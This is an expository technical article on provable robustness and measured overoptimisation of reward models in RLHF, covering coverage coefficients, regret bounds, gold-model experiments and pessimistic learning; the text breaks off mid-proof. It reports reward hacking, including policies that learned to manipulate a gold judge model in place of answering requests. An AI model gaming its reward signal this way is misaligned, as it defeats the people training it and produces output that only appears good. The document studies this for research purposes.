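# Provable robustness of reward models under coverage and optimisation assumptions

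## Reward models, coverage and what a robustness guarantee says

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response to a prompt. Companies that train language models use the score in place of human judgement, because people can't grade every response a training run produces. The true reward is the quality the score should measure, for instance how helpful a careful reader would find the response. Researchers also call the reward model a proxy reward, because the optimiser uses it without access to the true reward.

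A reward model can give a high score to a bad response, and optimisation tends to find such responses. Overoptimisation is the stage at which this score, the proxy reward, still rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Researchers have measured this in experiments that use a large reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of the true reward. Others try to rule out the harm by proof. Their theorems mostly bound the loss of true reward by assuming that the data cover the right responses and that the optimiser behaves in a stated way, and most of the difficulty lies in these two assumptions.

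Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code and training can use the result directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat these verifiable rewards as a complement to learned ones, since no checker captures helpfulness, tone or safety.

### From comparisons to a score

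Comparing two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one, so the data usually consist of comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on 21 language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check the latest sources. The annotator's preference for the second answer is one data point.

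The Bradley-Terry model links such choices to scores. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, this formula predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. With a gap of 1, it predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The network is usually a pretrained language model whose final output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number.

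The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted choice the same, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level. This is harmless for ranking policies on the same prompts, since the constant shifts them all equally. Large gaps are more of a problem because telling them apart takes a great many labels. For example, a gap of 5 predicts a 99.3% win rate and a gap of 6 predicts 99.8%. Error bounds for this kind of learning therefore grow exponentially with the range of the reward, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, regard as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

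Most proofs that start from the comparison data also assume realisability, meaning that the true reward is one of the functions the reward model can represent. Without this assumption, more data may not bring the model's score closer to the true reward.

### Three ways to optimise the score

In theoretical work, a language model is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy π₀ is the model before optimisation, which has typically had supervised training on human-written demonstrations. The optimised policy π should score higher than π₀ without moving too far from it.

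Reinforcement learning builds that wish into the objective. It maximises

(average of r over π's responses) − β · KL(π, π₀).

KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses sampled from π, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from π₀. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and changes the policy in small, clipped steps. The objective also has a closed-form solution, which gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Theorists call this policy an exponential tilt of the reference.

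Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. If the best policy is a tilt of the reference, the reward must equal β · log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and the comparisons. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. But the log-ratio is still an implicit reward model, and it can be wrong in the same ways as an explicit one.

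The third method, best-of-N selection, changes no weights. It draws N responses from the reference policy, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. Increasing N, like decreasing β in training, makes the output depend more strongly on the score.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A reward model learns mostly from responses that the reference policy gives often. Its accuracy elsewhere is anyone's guess, so theorists need a measure of how much the new policy favours responses that the reference rarely gives. The coverage coefficient is

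C = average of π/π₀ over π's own responses.

A policy identical to the reference has C = 1. The uniform coverage coefficient uses the largest value of π/π₀ over all responses instead of the average. It is never smaller than C and is often far larger.

Chi-squared divergence here means C − 1, which starts at zero, as in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025). Conventions differ, so comparing constants across papers requires checking each paper's definitions. Huang and colleagues' paper on KL-regularisation and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) halve the divergence, so C equals one plus twice their value. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) does not halve it, but uses "coverage coefficient" for the square root of C.

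KL and C can differ greatly when the new policy makes a rare response more common. Suppose the reference gives some response once in a million draws and the new policy gives it once in a hundred, with all other responses scaled down proportionally. The KL divergence is about 0.08, which suggests almost no change, but C is about 101. This is because KL takes the logarithm of the ratio, which turns 10,000 into 9.2, while C uses the ratio itself. C is always at least e raised to the KL divergence, so a large KL implies a large C, but a small KL puts no upper limit on C.

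### The inequality behind most of the guarantees

Let R be the true reward, and let MSE be the mean squared error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses, that is, the average of (r − R)² under π₀. The question is how large the average error can become once the policy moves to π. As long as π₀ gives every response that π gives, the answer takes two lines:

average of |r − R| under π = average of (π/π₀) · |r − R| under π₀

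≤ √(average of (π/π₀)² under π₀) · √(average of (r − R)² under π₀) = √(C · MSE).

The first line reweights the responses. The second applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and C appears because averaging (π/π₀)² under the reference equals averaging π/π₀ under the new policy. Tang and colleagues state the result as a lemma, and much of the analysis in Huang and colleagues' best-of-N paper relies on the same step.

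A small example illustrates the inequality and its limits. Suppose a prompt's ordinary responses all have a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. One bad response, which the reference policy produces 1% of the time, has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The squared error is 1 on that response and 0 on all others, so the MSE under the reference policy is 0.01.

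| How often the policy gives the bad response | KL | C | Largest ratio | Proxy reward | True reward | Actual error | Bound √(C · MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the reference) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.82 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.135 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Going down the table, the proxy reward rises from 0.505 to 1 while the true reward falls from 0.495 to 0. This overoptimisation requires only one mistake, on a response that the reference policy produces 1% of the time. An evaluator who inspects 100 responses from the reference policy has a 37% chance of never seeing that response.

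The bound is exact in the last row. Cauchy-Schwarz gives equality when the ratio π/π₀ is proportional to the error, and here both are zero except on the bad response, so no general inequality in terms of C and MSE can improve on this one. The bound is somewhat loose for the 10% policy because 0.82 of its C of 1.82 comes from ordinary responses, where there is no error to amplify.

Most of that slack disappears if we bound only the change in average error between the reference and the new policy. The same argument bounds this change by √((C − 1) · variance of the error). For the 10% policy this gives 0.09, which is exactly the rise from 0.01 to 0.1. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt also does not change the variance, which is useful because comparisons cannot determine that constant.

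Settings need not be extreme to reach the bottom of the table. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective gives the bad response 10% of the time when β is about 0.21 and 99.6% when β is 0.05. Best-of-10 selection returns it 9.6% of the time, and best-of-500 returns it 99.3%.

Both factors in the bound, the MSE and coverage, cause difficulties in practice. Tang and colleagues point out that we normally can't observe the MSE from preference labels, because a label records only which response was preferred, not how good either one was. They also split coverage into response and prompt parts. If users' prompts differ from those in the comparison data, the two amplification factors multiply, and a policy that has barely changed can still have poor coverage.

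The coverage factor C can also grow so large that the bound becomes vacuous, meaning that it exceeds the range of the reward and so excludes nothing. A KL divergence of 10 over a 200-token response means that the policy makes each token only about 5% likelier, on average, than the reference did. Yet C is then at least 22,000, and with an MSE of 0.01 the bound is at least 14.8, which is vacuous for a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

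### From reward error to regret

A bound on reward error is not yet a guarantee about the policy. For that, theorists use regret: the true reward of some comparison policy minus the true reward of the policy obtained. The comparison policy can be any policy one would have been glad to end up with. Regret splits into three gaps:

- true reward minus proxy reward, under the comparison policy;
- proxy reward of the comparison policy minus proxy reward of the policy obtained;
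- proxy reward minus true reward, under the policy obtained.

The proxy terms cancel when the gaps are added. The inequality bounds the gap under the comparison policy using that policy's own C, and the analyst can choose a comparison policy that the data cover well. The gap in proxy reward is zero or negative if the optimiser has found the policy with the highest proxy reward. With a KL penalty, it is at most β times the KL divergence of the comparison policy.

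That leaves the error under the policy obtained, which is where overoptimisation arises. The optimiser picks that policy because it scores well, and it may score well partly because the reward model overrates it. Nobody chose its C in advance, so an analyst who knows nothing more has to assume good coverage for every policy the optimiser might return, which is a strong assumption for a finite set of comparisons.

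The standard remedy is pessimism, which means choosing a policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, so that a response gets no credit for a high but uncertain score. When this works, the regret depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, not on how well they cover everything else. In the paper on KL-regularisation, Huang and colleagues call this kind of guarantee the gold standard of offline reinforcement learning and use it as their formal definition of robustness to overoptimisation. The best-of-N paper includes a proof that every algorithm needs some coverage.

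### What proofs assume about the optimiser

An optimisation assumption is any assumption about the optimiser, and those in use vary considerably in how closely they match real training.

The most convenient assumption is that the optimiser reaches the exact optimum. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) assume that post-training produces exactly the exponential tilt of the base model, which they call a simplification. It lets them compute the final policy from the reward function without modelling gradients, batches or stopping times. A real PPO run only approximates the tilt, so a guarantee about the tilt may not hold for the policy the run produces.

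A different assumption limits the optimisation pressure. Best-of-N selection is the simplest case because the procedure itself sets the limit. A given response appears among N draws with probability at most N · π₀, so π/π₀ never exceeds N, and neither does C. The error under the selected policy is then at most √(N · MSE) for any reward model, and Huang and colleagues' guarantee for best-of-N includes a term of exactly this form.

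A limit on KL divergence does not supply a usable bound on the ratio π/π₀. The one-in-a-million response above had a ratio of 10,000 at a KL of 0.08. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) therefore has to assume a bound on the ratio separately. It requires the bound only for policies within a stated KL distance of the reference, on the grounds that the KL penalty keeps training inside that region. This is a weaker assumption than a bound over all policies.

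Finally, a proof can follow a specific update rule step by step. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO builds, with exact gradients and a fixed learning rate. They construct a case with a single prompt in which the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Training raises the expected reward at every step, but the probability of the optimal response falls until it is exponentially small in 1/√ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward. Recovery then takes a number of steps that is also exponential in 1/√ε. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this decline.

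The reward in that construction is the true one. Nothing is wrong with the score, and the trouble comes entirely from the path that the optimiser takes. A theorem that assumes the exact optimum would have missed it. (The paper's "response coverage" is one divided by the probability of an optimal response, averaged over prompts. For a single prompt it equals C when the comparison policy is the model itself restricted to its optimal responses.)

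### Three things that "robust" can mean

Here, robustness to optimisation pressure means how much true reward remains as a policy optimises the proxy reward. Papers on reward models also use "robustness" for two other properties, and readers can easily mistake a result about one of them for a result about optimisation pressure.

One is robustness to corrupted training labels. Distracted annotators sometimes reverse a label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models this as a second stage after the Bradley-Terry choice. If the true probability that A beats B is p and the label flips with probability ε, A wins in the data with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). If p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, that probability is 74%, and a reward model that ignores the flipping learns a reward gap of 1.05 instead of the true 2.20. The paper also cites a result by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a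 10% increase in flipped labels can cut a model's win rate by 30%. In the inequality, bad labels raise the MSE but don't change C. A reward model trained on clean labels can still fail once the policy moves far enough.

The other is robustness to rewording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) test whether a reward model ranks two responses the same way after a change that should not matter, such as a paraphrase, a few typos or extra quotation marks around both. They applied 28 such transformations to an existing benchmark, and accuracy fell across the leading reward models. In the mathematics problems, the correct answer always came in one format and the wrong answer in another. When they swapped the formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, so part of the original score had come from the formatting.

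Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.89 with a fixed prompt and 0.24 across paraphrases of it.

Rewording failures matter here only as evidence about optimisation pressure. If a change of format moves the score but not the quality, an optimiser can raise the score by changing the format. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases. When they used it for alignment, the resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with a standard reward model.

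Passing a rewording test is much weaker evidence. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its result. Rephrasing changed their scores by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of samples. When the researchers paired solutions with the wrong questions, one model's scores dropped by about 0.8, as they should, but the other model still gave mostly high rewards. A policy trained against the second model could get reward for a well-written solution to a different problem, and testing more paraphrases would not have revealed this flaw.

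## Measured overoptimisation in experiments with a known true reward

Overoptimisation is hard to see in ordinary training because nobody knows the true reward. Researchers could pay people to grade samples throughout a run, but one smooth curve would take a very large number of grades. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model in place of human graders, and most later measurements copy their design. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that researchers use this design because human grading is expensive and too slow to return a score during training.

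### The gold-model design

Gao and colleagues started from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. They treated its score, the gold score, as the true reward. A policy generated pairs of responses to prompts, and the researchers labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, which gave 100,000 comparisons without any new human labels. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N selection or by PPO, and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

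The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the difference in size as a way to simulate the fact that human judgement is more complicated than the reward models that imitate it.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, best-of-N selection returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it returned a muddled sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, however. At 30,000 draws, the gold score for the riddle was back up to 0.55, and a clean curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

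### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues set the reference policy's average score to zero and plotted the gold score R against d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the averages well:

- best-of-N selection: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to each proxy (this β is not the weight of a KL penalty). Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gently. As the paper acknowledges, the reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the reference policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

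Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so the formulas describe the data rather than follow from a theory. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose using data with N up to 1,000, then predicted the gold scores for larger N, up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also give a simple theoretical model that explains only part of the curve. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward R plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then each extra unit of proxy score raises the true reward by Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(noise)) units on average. This fraction is between zero and one, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the experiments to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, which is a coverage problem.

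Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-N at a far higher KL, and its gold score also began to fall at a higher KL. A KL of 10 therefore indicates a different amount of optimisation for each method. The two methods' curves looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL.

### The KL divergence of best-of-N

For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues did not estimate the KL from samples. They used a formula:

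KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N. To derive this, we replace each response's score with its rank u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that u is uniform under the reference policy. The highest of N draws has density N · u^(N−1), which equals the ratio π/π₀ because the uniform density is 1. The KL is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the highest of N draws, which is log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u). The average of log u for these draws is −1/N, which gives the result.

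The formula gives a KL of 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. The same density gives a coverage coefficient of C = N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2, which agrees with the chi-squared bound in Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. C is the quantity that matters for regret bounds, and it is about 500 for best-of-1,000, even though the KL is only 5.9.

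The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, the KL is at most log 2, or 0.69, reached when selection always returns the better one, but the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. That is plausible for long answers and much less so for one-word answers, where a plot that uses the formula overstates how far the policy has moved.

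### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies did better. As their number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

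More data also improved gold scores, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Using four times as much distinct data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. Gao and colleagues found no clear law linking α and β to the amount of data.

In their experiments, the KL penalty, which is the standard safeguard, raised the proxy score reached at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score at that KL. Like stopping the run early, it only limited how far the policy moved. This is milder than the outright failure that is possible in theory when reward errors have heavy tails. The researchers warned that the result might depend on their training settings, and they ran the rest of their reinforcement learning without a penalty.

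Newer experiments mostly gave similar results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a 120-billion-parameter language model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. When they optimised policies against judges that scored without reasoning first, the gold score eventually fell, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with an online form of DPO, in which a judge model compares fresh pairs of responses throughout training. Cutting the regularisation weight from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold Elo rating from 357 to 1,122. Over the range they observed, strong regularisation mainly limited useful learning.

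But the choice of reference policy matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that weakening the KL penalty on a schedule gave notably better results than keeping it constant, and that periodically resetting the reference to the current policy did better still. The 2022 result concerned a fixed reference, so "KL penalties don't help" is too broad a reading of it.

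Another remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy between rounds. If α and β stay constant and distances add across rounds, Gao and colleagues' curve implies that splitting a run into k rounds raises the final gold score by β · d · log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

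### Methods without a separate reward model

Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which have only an implicit reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven regularisation strengths. Instead of a gold score, they used the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

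The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak regularisation, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d · (α − β · log d) with d = √KL, fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the 2022 formula. The experiments therefore support a hump-shaped curve in √KL, but they don't favour the logarithmic form over the quadratic one.

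Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to responses missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. If the reference policy gives those two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives them 49% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the third response 98%, because the data contain no comparisons involving the third response.

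This also helps explain why accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor predictor of policy performance. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward model had little or no correlation with the win rate. Raychev and colleagues found similarly that explicit judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed test set, yet in seven of eight matched settings they produced policies with a lower peak gold rating than judges that answered directly. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

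### How much reward M comparisons can buy

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses the missing scaling law for data. Its theorem bounds the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K, for any training method.

The model behind it is very simple. There is a fixed pool of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, independently of the others. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The base policy picks an admissible response without any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average. An informed policy sees the comparisons first, and its average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. Its gain over μ then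 satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum.

For the KL half, let P describe the world in which the informed policy chooses and Q the world in which the base policy chooses. For any function f, a standard inequality gives

average of f under P ≤ KL(P, Q) + log(average of e^f under Q).

Take f = t · (reward − μ) for some t > 0. Under Q the choice is independent of the rewards, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, as for any normal variable. Dividing by t gives

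gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). This half was not new. Mroueh had proved the same bound for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

The data half starts by counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Rewards are independent, so the data reveal nothing about any other response, and choosing one of those earns μ on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of (reward − μ) among the compared, admissible responses, or zero if none of them beats μ. There are at most 2pM such responses on average. Since e^(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(t(reward − μ)) over all of them,

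average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms (by Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the log of the left side) gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

Minimising over t again gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues show that the bound has the right form by constructing a case that nearly reaches it. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses at most M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. The base policy chooses uniformly among the admissible responses. The informed policy draws a random subset of at most e^K admissible responses and returns the best, at a KL cost of at most K. For large K and M, its gain approaches σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))). When labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well once the set is large.

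The construction ranks only about √(2M) responses, while the upper bound allows for 2M. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for a fixed p and large M the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2.

Because of the logarithm, reward increases slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises √(log M) from 3.03 to 3.72, or about 22%, and raises the upper bound from 4.45σ to 5.39σ. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 10,000 comparisons would take 10^16 comparisons.

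Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), because a larger one risks overoptimisation. The theorem supports only part of this advice. It proves that a larger budget brings no further gain, even with perfect use of the data, but not that it lowers the true reward. Overoptimisation can't occur in the construction, because the proxy score of a response is its average true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy brings, on average, exactly the true reward it predicts. Real proxies don't have this property, and the theorem doesn't show how much true reward might be lost by optimising them.

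### The experiment and the fit

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site and sampled 600 responses to each. They paired the responses to each prompt into 300 comparisons and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons in total. They then applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score over all values of N. They repeated the analysis with an exponential tilt of the same responses instead of best-of-N.

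With noiseless labels, the formula a + b√(log M) had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 across the three proxy sizes and both methods. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse, with R² of at most about 0.57 and 0.80 respectively. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's preference, a + b√(log M) had an R² of 0.95 to 0.96.

So the returns to data diminish quickly in this setting, but it is less certain that they follow √(log M) in particular. For the 0.6-billion proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well without label noise (0.990 against 0.992 for best-of-N) and slightly better with it. This isn't surprising, because the two functions have an R² of 0.998 with each other for ten values of M spaced evenly in √(log M) over this range. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin when labels were noiseless.

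The fit supports the theorem less than the high R² suggests. The theorem's independence assumption rules out generalising from one response to another, so data provide no information about responses that nobody compared. Every test response in the experiment was of this kind, so the theorem read literally predicts no gain, but the proxies did gain because they generalised. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised measure of generalisation but don't estimate it, and the fitted constants a and b can compensate for almost any value of p.

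Best-of-8,192 has a KL of 8.0 by the formula. If p were 1, the KL term would be smaller than the other term for every M above about 1,500, and the bound would stop rising there. But the measured gold score kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. Either p is effectively much smaller than 1, or the score rose because the proxies generalised better, which the theorem does not model.

The researchers checked on four prompts whether the gold scores were normally distributed. The scores were skewed towards low values on all four, so the fit held even though this assumption failed. The researchers did not test the construction, which compares every pair in a small set, whereas the experiment used each response in only one pair. They also did not train any policies, and they chose the best N using the gold score, which a developer with only human comparisons couldn't do.

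### What a gold model hides

An experiment with a gold model measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. In their riddle example, the answer that scored 0.55 at 30,000 draws was about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model preferred it to "A sponge", so the plot shows a recovery even though a person would call the answer wrong.

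Gold labels are also cleaner than human ones. In the 2022 experiment, the preferred response was always the one the gold model scored higher, while people disagree with one another and with themselves. Adding Bradley-Terry noise, as Aouad and colleagues did, simulates random errors but not shared biases, such as a preference for confident or long answers.

Under stronger optimisation, policies can exploit the gold model as well. In an experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learned to earn very high gold scores by manipulating the gold judge instead of answering the request. The researchers found this by reading the outputs, since the gold curve alone would have shown no overoptimisation.

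The proxy and gold models may also make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same family, as all the models in Raychev and colleagues' main experiments did. Their gold judge agreed with the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of human-written story pairs, but they did not measure its agreement with people on stories written by the trained policies. In one setting, 94% of the outputs at the gold rating's peak opened with the same line. The researchers also used a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. In 42 pairs, it preferred the story from the kind of policy that the gold model favoured, close to the 40 expected by chance.

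## Pessimistic learning from a fixed set of human comparisons

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate on the kinds of responses that people compared, but an optimiser selects high-scoring responses whether or not they resemble those. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved how much this mismatch can matter in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume a linear reward, meaning that each response has d known numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The features could be the output of a language model with its last layer removed.

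With n comparisons, maximum likelihood learns these weights with an error that shrinks like √(d/n), when the error in each direction is scaled by how much the data vary in that direction. But a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward can have an expected regret of at least 0.1, however large n is.

### One misleading comparison

The example that proves this has one prompt and four responses. The true weights are w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 0.1.

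| Response | Features | Reward formula | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | w₁ | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | w₂ | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and these determine w₂ accurately. Only the remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives information about w₁. Response 2 is worse than response 3 by one point, but under the Bradley-Terry model the annotator still prefers it 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted w₁ is positive. Response 1 outscores response 4 by w₁, so the policy picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 compared with response 4. The proof multiplies the 27% (rounded down to 26%) by a 50% chance that the other comparisons come out roughly as expected, which gives an expected regret of at least 0.13.

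The pessimistic method keeps every weight vector that is statistically compatible with the data and scores each policy by its lowest reward under any of them. The uncertainty about w₂ shrinks like 1/√n, but the uncertainty about w₁ stays the same because only one comparison ever informs it. The penalty on responses 1 and 2 therefore remains, while the penalty on response 4 vanishes, and regret falls like 1/√n. The data cover response 4 even though nobody compared it with anything, because its advantage over response 3 is w₂, which is also the difference between responses 1 and 2.

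The general proof bounds the three gaps that make up regret. With high probability the true weights lie in the compatible set, so the pessimistic score of the chosen policy can't exceed its true reward, and the gap where overoptimisation arises can't be positive. The chosen policy maximises the pessimistic score, so the second gap can't be positive either. The remaining gap is the error under the comparison policy, which depends on how well the data cover that policy. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

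The failure depends on an odd way of collecting data, in which responses 2 and 3 are compared only once, however large n is. If such comparisons made up a fixed 1% of the data, maximum likelihood would eventually learn w₁ and choose response 4. The theorem shows that maximum likelihood can still fail on a large dataset when a pair is rare within it.

The pessimistic method is also hard to use outside the linear case. A developer can't easily compute the compatible set for a neural network, and the researchers' error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that more data does not remove. They suggest regularising towards the original policy as a practical substitute.

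### The max-min objective

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, allow any family of reward functions and replace the compatible set with a penalty. Their method solves

max over π, min over r: η · [average of r(a) − r(b) − β · KL(π, π₀)] + L(r).

Here a is a response from the policy π, b is a response from a fixed baseline policy, and L(r) is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the human comparisons. The minimisation selects a reward function that explains the data well but gives π a low score, and the method chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest. Subtracting r(b) is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

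The measure of coverage is also defined on differences. Call it D, to keep it apart from the coverage coefficient C. It is the largest value, over all reward functions r in the family, of

(average error in r(a) − r(b), for a from π and b from the baseline) / √(average squared error in r's differences on the compared pairs),

or zero if that is negative. An error only counts towards D if some function in the family can make it. If every function that fits the compared pairs also predicts π's advantage correctly, D is small even when π's responses rarely appear in the data. By the same Cauchy-Schwarz step as before, D² is at most C, computed for pairs of responses.

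The theorem assumes realisability, rewards between 0 and a known limit R (here a number, not the true reward), and a finite D for the comparison policy π. With N comparisons, the regret is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

[√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (D² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π, π₀)] / (4√N).

The complexity term ι is √log(K/δ), where K is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole family closely.

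The argument behind a bound of this form is short. Let π̂ be the policy that the method returns.

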